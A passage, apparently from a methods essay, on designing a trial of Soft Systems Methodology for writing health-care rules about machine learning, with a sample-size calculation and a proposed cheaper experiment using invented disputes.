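| Dissent is accurate | Each party that objected checks the record of its objection. |
| The rule lasts | Researchers find out after 12 months whether the organisation still follows it. |
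| Cost | Everyone records their hours. |

The trial should not count agreement as success, because a facilitator can get more signatures by pressing people harder. The private question a week later would expose this. Satisfaction is also a poor measure, because many people felt heard in a session where one man did a third of the talking. The outsiders who test the rules should not know which method produced them, so somebody would first have to remove any mention of models from the rules.

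The difficulty is the number of organisations. Suppose a rule counts as usable if it passes the first three tests in the table, and that a proportion *p*₁ of ordinary meetings and *p*₂ of SSM studies produce a usable rule. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about this many organisations, where *p̄* is the average of the two proportions:

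*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If SSM raised the proportion from 40% to 60%, the trial would need 97 organisations in each group, or 194 in all. That is about four times the number of health-care studies in the 2020 review. If SSM raised it from 30% to 70%, 24 in each group would be enough, but an effect that large seems unlikely. Even the larger trial could not show whether SSM prevents harm to patients, because serious mistakes are too rare.

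A cheaper first step would be to give the same invented dispute to many small groups, each with a real doctor, a manager, a patient and a disabled person, and have half of the groups use SSM. Because every group would start from the same facts, outsiders could compare the groups' rules directly, and the researchers could count how many groups noticed, for example, that an alert might go to a violent husband. Organisations may be willing to help recruit participants. *Sociotechnical challenge modeling* describes a field experiment in which 26 managers, data scientists, care professionals and other practitioners from two British organisations tried a card-based workshop on machine learning in health and social care.

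Testing SSM on groups with an invented dispute could show whether it produces clearer rules and better records of who wanted what, but not whether it protects weaker participants, because none of the patients would depend on the doctor in their group. Researchers would have to study that in working clinics, and could begin by comparing what patients say in private interviews with what they say in the meetings.
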